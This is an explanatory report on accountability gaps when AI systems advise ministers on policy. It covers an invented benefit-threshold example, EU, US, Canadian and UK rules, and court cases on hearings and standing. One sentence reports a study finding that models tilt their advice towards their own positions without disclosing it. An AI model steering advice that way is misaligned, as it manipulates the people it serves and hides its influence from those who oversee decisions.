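# Oversight of AI systems that advise on strategic decisions

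## Individual decisions, strategic decisions and advice

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide individual cases, such as whether a particular person gets a benefit or a visa. AI systems now also help at an earlier stage, with the reading, estimating and writing that ministers and officials do when they choose policies, draft rules and weigh options. Many of these systems are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

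Oversight means arrangements that let someone other than the user find out what an AI system contributed, question the people who relied on it and correct mistakes. These arrangements are old and fairly well developed for individual decisions, because the person affected is told of the decision and can ask for reasons and appeal. But policy advice goes to a minister, and the people it eventually affects are not told of it and may not know it exists.

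### Two kinds of decision

An individual decision applies a rule to one identified person or firm, such as when a caseworker refuses a benefit claim or a tax office fines a company. A strategic decision is a choice of policy, rule, budget or course of action that binds or affects many people at once, such as setting the maximum income at which people can claim the benefit.

Administrative lawyers drew a similar distinction long before AI. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2007)7* (2007), a non-binding code of good administration, separates individual decisions from regulatory ones, which "consist of generally applicable rules". Under the code, a person who faces an adverse individual decision should normally get a hearing beforehand, a statement of the legal and factual grounds, personal notice and directions for an appeal. For a general rule, the code recommends only publication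 and some opportunity for the people affected to take part in preparing it. Some decisions, such as one to build an airport, do not fit clearly into either category because they contain no general rule and have no single addressee. For these, the code recommends consultations, hearings or public enquiries. Building an airport is still a strategic decision in the sense above, since it affects many people at once.

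Officials have long taken strategic decisions with the help of policy models, which are mathematical or computer models whose results they use to choose or justify a policy. An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a strategic decision that a person or body still formally takes, for example when a minister signs it. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, distinguish levels of AI assistance in decisions to go to war. The lowest level is spotting vehicles in an image, and the highest is taking in a broad range of data and offering scenarios, perhaps with recommendations. Governments otherwise give this highest level of work to senior analysts. Its civilian equivalent is preparing an options paper.

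### What accountability requires

In everyday political talk, "accountability" covers almost anything good about government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a narrower, testable meaning: a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences range from a fine to a lost career, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum, because parliament can press the minister to act on the findings.

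Transparency alone does not amount to accountability under this definition. A ministry could publish the name of every AI tool it uses without having to answer questions about any of them. Keeping records is not enough either. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's scheme to AI record-keeping, treats a log as support for accountability where it helps an actor give an account to a forum. The AI adviser cannot be the actor under this definition, because software cannot resign or pay a fine. The account has to come from the minister, the officials who commissioned the advice or the company that supplied the system.

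Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Parliamentary systems usually respond by holding the person at the top responsible for everything. That seems right as a rule about who should answer to parliament for decisions informed by AI advice, since the minister answers for the department whatever the source of the briefing. The rule helps less with making sure the minister can explain the advice. A minister who has read only a two-page summary cannot explain which studies the AI system left out, and neither can the official who wrote the summary if nobody kept the system's output.

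### Where advice can move a decision

A hypothetical ministry pays a benefit to 400,000 people. Costs are rising, and the minister asks an AI adviser for help. Politicians have always depended on people who "filter, synthesize, and frame information for action", as *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of Romanian legislation, puts it. That study treats the politician as a principal who delegates work to an agent and knows less than the agent about how the work was done. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) divide policymaking into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information and then drafting, and they assume that none of these steps is neutral. For the ministry, it helps to divide the process into slightly smaller steps.

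An adviser's influence starts with how it frames the question. Framing, in the political science definition used in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), means emphasising some aspects of an issue over others: what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what would remedy it. If the first memo describes rising claims as a sign that work pays too little compared with the benefit, a stricter income threshold looks like the natural response. If the memo starts from falling wages or worsening health, the threshold hardly comes up.

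Then someone has to list the options. Suppose the paper offers a small cut in the threshold, a large cut and a freeze. The minister chooses freely among these but never considers a training scheme, because the paper did not list it. Müller and colleagues make this point about war, arguing that the technology sets the range of possibilities in advance and tends to lack creativity because it works from the past. Fourie and colleagues note that what is missing from a language model's training text is largely missing from what it produces.

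The adviser next selects evidence, and some errors at this stage are easier to catch than others. An official can look up a cited study and find that it does not exist. The omission of a real study is harder to notice, because the summary can read just as well without it.

The minister will also want estimates of how many people would lose the benefit, how much money the ministry would save and how many claimants would find work. Such an estimate can settle an argument inside a ministry, because a colleague who doubts it needs another estimate to replace it.

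Data alone cannot settle how much hardship a given saving is worth, so a recommendation also requires a value judgement. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system resolves such a trade-off while appearing neutral, and argues that in the most contested cases AI should set out the trade-off and leave the choice to people. There is some support for this concern in *Advising or Convincing?* by Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), which found that models often tilt their advice towards their own positions without disclosing it.

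The wording of a rule decides who falls under it, so drafting is less clerical than it looks. For example, the text may have to specify whether "income" means the claimant's income or the household's, and whether a new threshold applies to people who already receive the benefit. An adviser that fills in these details while drafting has made policy, even if the minister had settled everything else. Fourie and colleagues think drafting is perhaps what language models currently do best in policymaking, so officials have good reason to hand it over.

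A minister can read a recommendation and reject it, but has no such chance to judge an option or study that the AI system left out of the paper. Checking only the final recommendation will therefore miss much of the system's influence on the decision.

### The benefit threshold: an invented example

Suppose first that the ministry keeps the threshold unchanged and uses software to apply it to each file. The software errs in 1% of cases, so 4,000 of the 400,000 claimants receive a letter with the wrong decision. That is a serious failure, but each letter is addressed to a named person, who can appeal by showing that the facts or the rule support a different decision. If enough appeals succeed, somebody in the ministry will probably suspect the software.

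Now suppose the case-handling software works perfectly and the mistake is in the advice. The AI adviser overstates how many people would take a job if a stricter threshold ended their benefit. The minister relies on this estimate and signs the stricter rule. Letters that correctly apply the new rule end support for 40,000 people, and far fewer of them find work than the briefing predicted.

A claimant who appeals will lose, because the tribunal checks the letter against the rule and the two agree. An auditor who samples the letters will report an error rate of zero. An error in advice can thus produce no wrongly decided cases, so procedures that look for such cases will not find it. Some legal systems let people challenge the rule itself, but a claimant must first learn about the estimate.

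To trace the mistake, someone has to obtain the briefing, wait for employment data and then work out how many people would have found jobs under the old threshold. Müller and colleagues regard this kind of comparison as impossible for decisions to start a war, since nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. It is easier for a benefit reform, because the ministry could introduce the threshold in some regions before others, or compare people just above it with people just below. Even a clear finding that the estimate was wrong would not show that it changed the decision. If the minister wanted the savings and would have signed anyway, the adviser's error made no difference to the 40,000.

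The example does not show that AI advice is worse than the human advice it replaces. Its numbers are invented, including the gap between 4,000 and 40,000, and a human economist could overstate the same effect with the same result. Forecasting how people respond to a reform is hard by any method. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, built a language model to predict pension enrolment among flexible workers in China, partly because pilot programmes are expensive and conventional econometric methods can be unreliable for hypothetical scenarios. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that their method predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, though it did worse on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Whether 78% is good enough for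 a ministry depends on how often its own economists would have been right about the same experiments.

### Language models and equation-based models

The ministry could have obtained its figures from a conventional policy model instead. The European Commission's *EUROMOD* is a real one. It calculates taxes and benefits for a representative sample of households in each EU country, using survey data on incomes and family circumstances and a coded version of each country's rules. To test a stricter threshold, an analyst runs the model under the old rule and the new one and compares the results. In a model of this type the change in spending is

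$$\Delta C = \sum_i w_i\,[\,b(x_i, T_{new}) - b(x_i, T_{old})\,]$$

where $x_i$ describes the circumstances of household $i$ in the sample, $w_i$ is the number of real households it stands for, $T$ is the threshold and $b$ is the benefit formula.

This sum contains no employment effect because EUROMOD is static and assumes that people behave as before when their benefits change. Economists who want the effect have to add it. *EUROLAB* (Narazani, Colombino and Palma, 2023) does so with a further model of how working hours and labour-force participation respond to a reform. The assumptions in that model may be wrong, but they are explicit, so a critic can identify one that seems too optimistic and change it.

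A language model produces numbers differently. It splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Any employment estimate in the answer comes from this process, unless the system also ran a separate calculation.

This affects what an auditor can inspect. EUROMOD has a free software licence, and its country reports compare its results with official statistics. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on checking analysis, says analysts should keep an assumptions log, which records each assumption, its effect, who made it and who signed it off. The guidance usually classes AI models as black boxes, whose inner workings people cannot see or easily understand. It also classes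 proprietary models as black boxes, so a conventional model that a consultancy keeps secret may be no easier to examine. Some developers let anyone download a language model's parameters, but these have no labels such as "employment response" to show an auditor what they represent. If an auditor asks the model to explain its figure, it generates more text by the same process, and that text may or may not describe how it produced the figure.

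A language model's analysis is also harder to rerun. Given the same data and rules, EUROMOD returns the same result. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, and their output can vary even at temperature zero, the least random setting. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at that setting for GPT-4o-mini and about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small, older models, and the wording of their answers overlapped heavily, so many of the differences may have been trivial. Providers also change their commercial models without announcing it, which is a bigger obstacle for an inquiry that starts two years later. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends recording the model version, settings and date, and archiving the raw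 outputs. This advice is for researchers, but a ministry would need the same records to reconstruct a briefing.

EUROMOD takes the threshold as a number, so the wording of the question makes no difference to its result. Wording can change a language model's answer, but the evidence on how much it matters is mixed. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models one table of genetic data and two prompts with nearly the same meaning, each asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. The two lists were almost identical for some models but had very little in common for others, even where each prompt on its own gave highly stable answers. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the gap. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question about a parliamentary motion sometimes flipped the answers of smaller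 models but barely affected those of larger ones. An official who gets the same answer after asking the same question five times has therefore learned little about how the model would answer a differently worded question.

A single system can also combine the two approaches. An AI adviser can write the code for an equation-based model, run it and report the result. The ministry can then keep the code, inspect it and rerun it with a different threshold. But the adviser will still have chosen the equations and which result to put in the first line of the briefing.

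## What current AI and data laws cover

In the benefit example, the ministry's location determines whether any law required somebody to test the adviser behind the mistaken employment estimate or to disclose its use. In the EU, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom also have policy documents on AI that bind government departments but are not statutes.

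### Decisions about one person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example where a national law authorises the decision, but these come with safeguards such as a right to human review.

Although a minister signed the threshold, the decision may still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view of what counts as a decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the weights secret and argued that lenders took the decisions. The court ruled that producing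 the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have lacked protection, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency, which did know, would have had no duties under Article 22.

The SCHUFA ruling probably does not cover the 40,000 people who lost the benefit. Their case is similar in that the minister drew strongly on the adviser's estimate, but SCHUFA's score was a probability about one identifiable person, whereas the adviser's estimate describes a population rather than any particular claimant. The ruling would probably apply if the adviser had instead scored each claimant's chance of finding work and caseworkers had stopped payments because of those scores.

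Other parts of the GDPR apply if the ministry gives claimants' records to the adviser. The ministry then needs a legal basis for using the records, must keep them secure and may have to assess the risks to the claimants. These duties protect personal data, but a ministry could meet all of them and still get a badly wrong employment estimate.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making can apply to a tool that only helps an official assess an application. Its 2023 wording covers systems used to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". A department using a covered system must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire that sets how much notice, explanation, expert review and human involvement the system needs. A new threshold affects the legal rights of many clients, so one could argue that it is an administrative decision. But the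 wording refers to a decision or assessment "about a client", and the employment estimate is an assessment of a policy, so the directive very likely does not cover it.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act's main duties on testing, records and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Apart from AI in regulated products such as machinery, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists a few specific uses in each of eight areas, including employment, policing and migration. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive.

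Point 5(a) of the annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate "the eligibility of natural persons" (people, as opposed to companies) for essential benefits, so the ministry's case-handling software counts as high-risk. The adviser does not evaluate anyone's eligibility, although its estimate helped determine who would be eligible.

In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits, and the caseworker remains responsible for the decision. The Commission classes this chatbot as high-risk because its answers materially influence the outcome. If an official asked the same kind of chatbot where to set the threshold for everyone, the list of high-risk uses would not cover that use.

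The adviser thus escapes because of what it advises on. The presence of a human decision-maker makes no difference at this stage, since the European Commission treats the intended purpose as the only relevant test and says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Human involvement can matter later, under Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

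- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, and a provider cannot obtain it just by adding a requirement for human involvement. The Commission also says that a system which produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case does more than prepare for the assessment. An adviser that recommends a threshold would therefore have trouble qualifying, but it does not need the exemption because it is not in the high-risk category.

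Point 7(b) covers systems that assess the risk a person poses on entering an EU country. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude from this point systems that produce aggregate figures on migration flows or staffing, if their outputs are not linked to identified individuals. An estimate of how many claimants will find work is aggregate in the same way. The adviser might still come within the rules if it is connected to the case-handling software, because the Commission treats connected components as one system when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision for a listed purpose.

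EU legislators included at least one collective harm in Annex III, alongside harms to individuals. The Commission notes that several of the listed uses, but not all, refer to natural persons. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence "the outcome of an election or referendum", which is a collective result, and the Commission suggests that this can extend to redrawing constituency boundaries.

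Point 8 is headed "administration of justice and democratic processes", but the two uses it lists are narrower than the heading and do not include advice to ministers. Point 8(a) concerns courts and bodies that settle disputes out of court. A system that helps a judge research the law for an appeal against the new threshold is high-risk, but one that helped the ministry write the threshold is not.

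Point 8(b) covers a system only if voters are directly exposed to its output. According to the European Commission's worked examples, it covers a chatbot that tries to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. It does not cover a system that selects topics for a campaign or one that monitors the proposals and amendments of elected officials. An AI adviser that told the minister which threshold would be most popular would presumably not be covered either, since only the minister would read the answer.

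These readings are provisional. The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the introductory part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

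The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet either, even to the case-handling software. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

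### Lawmaking and rulemaking under the AI Act

*Risks Without Rights?*, by the administrative law scholars Rangone and Megale (2025), is the most detailed study of this gap. It sorts the uses of AI in making laws and regulations into three groups by how close each comes to the decision.

Core uses of AI form part of the decision-making. One is writing legal text, as when the city of Porto Alegre in Brazil approved an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Another is searching existing law for rules to repeal or simplify. A third is sorting and summarising public consultation comments. Rangone and Megale describe different risks for each. Drafting software may introduce errors or narrow the decision-maker's judgement. Software that looks for burdensome rules may count obligations but miss the exemptions that soften them, and its results may depend on whether the people who commissioned it favoured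 deregulation. A consultation tool may merge comments from different groups and make a minority opinion look like the majority's.

Quasi-core uses fall between taking part in a decision and supporting it. The Italian and Brazilian parliaments use AI to group amendments with similar wording, which is harmless unless similarly worded amendments have different legal effects. Rangone and Megale also count regulatory impact assessment as quasi-core. This is the analysis of costs and benefits that officials prepare before adopting a rule. They found few examples of AI doing it, including an experiment by Germany's Federal Statistical Office to find passages in draft rules that change compliance costs. They are fairly relaxed about AI that collects data or adds up burdens. Their main worry there is that a system trained on past data may miss new risks or assume that people will behave as they did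 before. They think people should guide choices about how to weigh benefits against costs or put a value on human life.

Ancillary uses, such as transcribing debates and translating documents, do not affect the content of a law. Rangone and Megale think these uses are unlikely to harm anyone's fundamental rights directly.

The benefit adviser belongs to two groups. Its employment estimate is quasi-core because it is a form of impact assessment, while its draft of the rule is core. In the example, the estimate caused the harm and the draft had no errors, so closeness to the legal text is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. The ancillary group is also too broad, because it includes LLaMandement, a French language model that summarises legislative proposals for meetings between ministries. A summary can leave out a provision that a minister would have objected to, so it seems odd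 to class summarising with transcription as clerical work.

Rangone and Megale's legal argument about Annex III is stronger. The annex does not mention lawmaking or rulemaking, and they read "democratic processes" in point 8 as confined to elections and voting, much as the Commission later did in its draft guidelines. Several other protections then do not apply, because they depend on the same list. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, but a ministry has no such duty for a system outside Annex III. National authorities can act against AI systems "presenting a risk", but Rangone and Megale argue that this power does not help either, since its definition of risk refers to EU product legislation that does not deal with rulemaking.

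The Commission can amend Annex III without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure it issues under powers granted by the legislators. Under Article 7 of the Act, it may add or change uses only within the eight existing areas, and a new use must pose a risk at least as great as those already listed. None of these areas covers lawmaking. To add AI drafting tools, the Commission would have to present the writing of rules as a democratic process, which Rangone and Megale find highly questionable. They understand "democratic process" to mean the expression of the collective will through voting or taking part in decisions. Creating a ninth area would require the Commission to review the Act under Article 112 and the Parliament and Council to pass an amendment. Rangone and Megale consider a fundamental revision unrealistic and look mostly to guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct.

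This may be slightly too pessimistic. If democratic processes include taking part in decisions, a public consultation seems to count as one, and the Commission could try to add consultation tools on that basis. Rangone and Megale do not discuss another possible route for the benefit adviser. Area 5 is headed "access to and enjoyment of" essential services and benefits, and a system used to set the eligibility threshold plainly affects access to a benefit. The Commission would still have to show a comparable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the addition might be challenged in court. Even if the addition stood, it would cover advice on benefit rules but not on most other subjects, such as taxation or defence.

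### Duties that reach some advisers

Besides its high-risk list, the AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which most language-model advisers run on. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and secure them against intrusion. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

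If the ministry's adviser runs on a leading commercial model, someone has had to test part of it. Rangone and Megale suggest that a public authority that builds such a model into its own system takes on the same obligations. That seems doubtful, because the obligations apply to model providers, and a ministry that connects its software to a purchased model would not normally be one. Rangone and Megale also point out a gap for models made in-house. The obligations start when a provider places a model on the market in the course of a commercial activity, so a ministry that trains a small model for its own use may have none.

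The larger limitation is that a provider tests for dangers the model might pose across the whole market, such as help with cyberattacks. The provider does not check how well the model predicts employment among benefit claimants in one country, and it cannot know that a minister relied on its prediction.

Article 50 of the Act contains transparency duties. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reported that these would apply from 2 August 2026 and that the Commission had issued guidelines on them on 20 July. Three of the duties might concern the adviser:

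- People who interact directly with an AI system must be able to know that they are doing so. The official who typed the question knew already.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. Providers of some systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A mark could help an auditor recognise an AI-written briefing, provided that it survives copying and retyping.
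- An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The last duty could apply to the published rule, since Rangone and Megale think it may extend to official journals. But officials normally review a rule before a minister signs it, and the exemption then applies. The briefing with the mistaken estimate was never published, so the duty would not cover it. Rangone and Megale, who wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, also found it unclear whether "interacting" covers systems that draft rules or assess their impact, or only chatbots and similar systems.

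The EU also keeps a public database of high-risk systems. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must still register its system there, but the 2026 amendments reduced the information required, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Providers of AI advisers outside Annex III do not have to register them.

The American rules come closer to covering the estimate itself. Memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a "principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. A rule that ends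 support for 40,000 people is binding, so if the estimate was a principal basis for it, there is a reasonable case that the adviser was high-impact.

An agency could resist that conclusion by saying that the estimate was one consideration among several, which would be hard to disprove without the internal papers. It could also note that the memo refers to the access of "an individual or entity" and requires a route of appeal, which suggests that its drafters had individual cases in mind. The agency makes the classification itself, so the people who relied on the adviser may work for the organisation that decides whether the duties apply. The memo also requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. This inventory is not limited to high-impact AI, so the adviser should be listed whatever its classification.

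The wording of Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard fits an AI adviser best. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public and tools with "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". The decision does not have to be about one person. A central government department that used an AI adviser to set a benefit threshold should publish a record of the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight, unless an exemption such as national security applies. The department still has to judge whether the influence was significant, and it may regard a general chatbot on officials' computers as office software.

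The standard also requires much less than the high-risk rules do. A department can comply by describing the tool, without testing its estimates or giving claimants any way to challenge them. The record describes a tool's general use, so a reader might learn that the ministry uses an AI adviser for policy analysis but not that it supplied the figure behind this threshold.

The table shows whether each instrument covers the adviser in the example. "Caught" means the instrument imposes a duty because of this use, or imposes one on the underlying model.

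| Instrument | Trigger | Is the adviser caught? | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects on a person; after SCHUFA, also a score that others draw on strongly | No, because the estimate is not about an identifiable person | None under Article 22; other GDPR duties apply if it uses personal data |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | An intended purpose on the high-risk list | No, because the list does not include policy advice or rulemaking | None |
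| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the EU market | The underlying commercial model is; a model made in-house may not be | The provider documents the model and, if it is among the most powerful, tests it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Interaction with people, or AI-generated content | In part | The provider marks the output; human review removes the duty to label published text |
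| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An administrative decision or related assessment "about a client" | Very probably not | None |
| US memo M-25-21 | Output that is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Arguably, and the agency decides | If high-impact, testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals; in either case, an inventory entry |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | "Significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect | Yes, if the department accepts that the influence was significant | A published description of the tool |

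## Why accountability attaches to individual cases

Courts developed the focus on individual decisions long before AI, in disputes about taxes and professional fees. Most of their reasons apply to any general rule, whether a person or an AI system advised on it.

### Hearings

Denver divided the cost of paving a street among the owners of the adjoining land and invited them to object in writing. They did, but the city set their shares without holding a hearing. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this denied them due process of law because they should have had a chance to support their objections with argument and evidence.

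The owners also objected to the paving itself. The city charter required a petition for the work from the owners of most of the land along the street, and the trial court agreed that there had been no proper petition. But the charter let the city council settle that question conclusively, and the Supreme Court saw no need for a hearing at that stage as long as the owners got one about their shares. They could contest their bills but not the mistake that had led to the paving, much as the claimants in the benefit example can contest their letters but not the employment estimate.

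Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a general measure in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). State boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a company that owned land there complained that it had received no hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the court, said that a rule for more than a few people cannot give each of them a direct voice. The state could have doubled the tax rate without hearing every taxpayer, and he saw no relevant difference between that and raising every valuation. He wrote that people are protected from bad general rules by "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". Holmes distinguished the paving case because it involved a small number of owners whom the tax affected exceptionally and on individual grounds.

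This argument is more convincing for Denver's property owners than for benefit claimants. The property owners were presumably a large and fairly wealthy part of the electorate, and all of them faced the same increase. The 40,000 people who lose the benefit are too many for individual hearings, and they probably don't have enough votes to make a minister lose an election.

English law has a similar rule. In *Bates v Lord Hailsham of St Marylebone and others* (1972), a committee that included the Lord Chancellor was about to abolish the fixed scale of fees that solicitors had charged for property transactions for nearly 90 years. An association representing about 2,900 of the country's 26,000 solicitors wanted perhaps two more months to respond, and one of its members asked the Chancery Division for an injunction on the afternoon of the committee's meeting. Mr Justice Megarry refused. He held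 that officials have a general duty of fairness when they administer, but not when they make legislation, including the secondary legislation that ministers and committees issue under an act. He acknowledged that governments never consult many of the people whom such legislation seriously affects, "and yet they have no remedy". Parliament had told the committee to consider comments from the Law Society, the main professional body, and he would not add a duty to hear anyone else.

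The duty to hear people can also apply to decisions that affect a whole group. Megarry accepted an earlier ruling that Liverpool's council had to hear taxi owners before deciding how many taxi licences to grant, although that was a question of policy. He distinguished that case from the one before him because the council was using a licensing power, not making law. The High Court summarised the English position in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute about the reburial of Richard III. It said that judges can sometimes use common-law principles to fill gaps in a statute, but that a duty to consult must have defined limits and judges should not impose one that an elected body chose to leave out.

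### Standing to sue

A court can review a general rule only if someone has the right to bring the case, which US federal courts call standing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that affects the plaintiff in particular and has happened or is about to happen. The injury must also be traceable to the conduct in question, and a court must be able to redress it. The plaintiffs, conservation groups that objected to a rule narrowing the geographic reach of the Endangered Species Act, lost for lack of standing, and the Court did not decide whether the rule was right. A summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law, notes that standing was especially difficult to show because the government's action was directed at third parties, not at the groups.

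The 40,000 claimants could easily meet this test once the ministry stopped their payments. But if the AI adviser left a training scheme out of the options paper, and the minister never considered it as a result, an unemployed person whom the scheme would have helped would find it much harder to show an injury. That person might not even know there was anything to complain about. The standing requirement therefore makes it easier to challenge what a government did than what it overlooked.

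### Fuller's argument about many-sided problems

Even a claimant with standing may be asking a judge to do something courts do badly. The best-known version of this argument is by the American legal theorist Lon Fuller. *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994) describes his work as influential in both England and North America. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), Fuller defines adjudication by the assured opportunity it gives affected people to present evidence and reasoned arguments to the person who decides. Some problems make this participation meaningless, and he calls them polycentric, or many-centred.

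Suppose a court had to set the price of aluminium. A rise would change the demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, which would have further effects. A three-cent rise and a four-cent rise would affect different people, so the court could not even decide whom to invite to the hearing. Fuller compares this to a spider web, where pulling one strand redistributes tension across the whole web and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern of tension. He thought such problems needed either a manager who gives directions or a contract between the parties.

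The benefit threshold is polycentric in this sense. A lower threshold may change how many hours people work, which may in turn change wages, rents and claims for other benefits. A judge hearing one claimant's case would see very little of this.

But Fuller also says that the distinction is often a matter of degree and that nearly every case has some polycentric elements. In one of his examples, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the same reasoning applies to every crossing on the line, the construction might kill more people than the underpasses would save.

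A court could also consider the employment estimate separately from the rest of the problem. Predicting how many claimants would take a job is difficult, but two economists could present evidence and argue about it before a judge. Fuller's argument gives courts a good reason not to choose the threshold, but a much weaker reason not to examine a factual claim on which the minister relied.

### Remedies and personal data

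A successful appeal normally changes the result only for the person who brought it. If a tribunal orders the ministry to pay one claimant, the ministry can still treat the next claimant as before. A challenge to the rule itself can achieve more, because a court may strike the rule down for everyone, but American courts will not usually supervise how an agency works. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged a federal programme that consisted of about 1,250 separate decisions on public land. The Supreme Court held that judges can review specific, identifiable actions but cannot order wholesale reform of an agency's operations, according to PastPaperHero's *Lujan v. Nat'l Wildlife Fed'n*, a case brief for law students. The new benefit threshold would count as a specific action, but the ministry's general practice of asking an AI adviser for employment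 estimates probably would not. Even if a court struck down the threshold, the ministry could therefore use the same system's figures for the next reform.

Data protection law also focuses on individuals. The GDPR gives people the right to see data held about them and to have errors corrected. A claimant can use these rights if the ministry's file shows the wrong income, but nobody has a corresponding right to correct a forecast about 400,000 people.

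### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals over benefit cases have influenced how governments think about automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded repayments from people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no earnings. The government wrongly claimed debts from about 433,000 people.

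In 2017, members of the appeals tribunal found the error in several individual cases, ruling that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to a higher forum, where a decision would have been public, and it continued to send the same demands to other people for more than two years.

The royal commission that investigated the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention this. This omission from policy advice was one of the most damaging failures, and ministers could not have noticed it by reading the proposal more carefully. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to audit them.

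In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back all of their childcare benefits over small errors. An algorithm helped it choose which applications to check, and it gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Many parents who appealed lost, because until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms used by public bodies.

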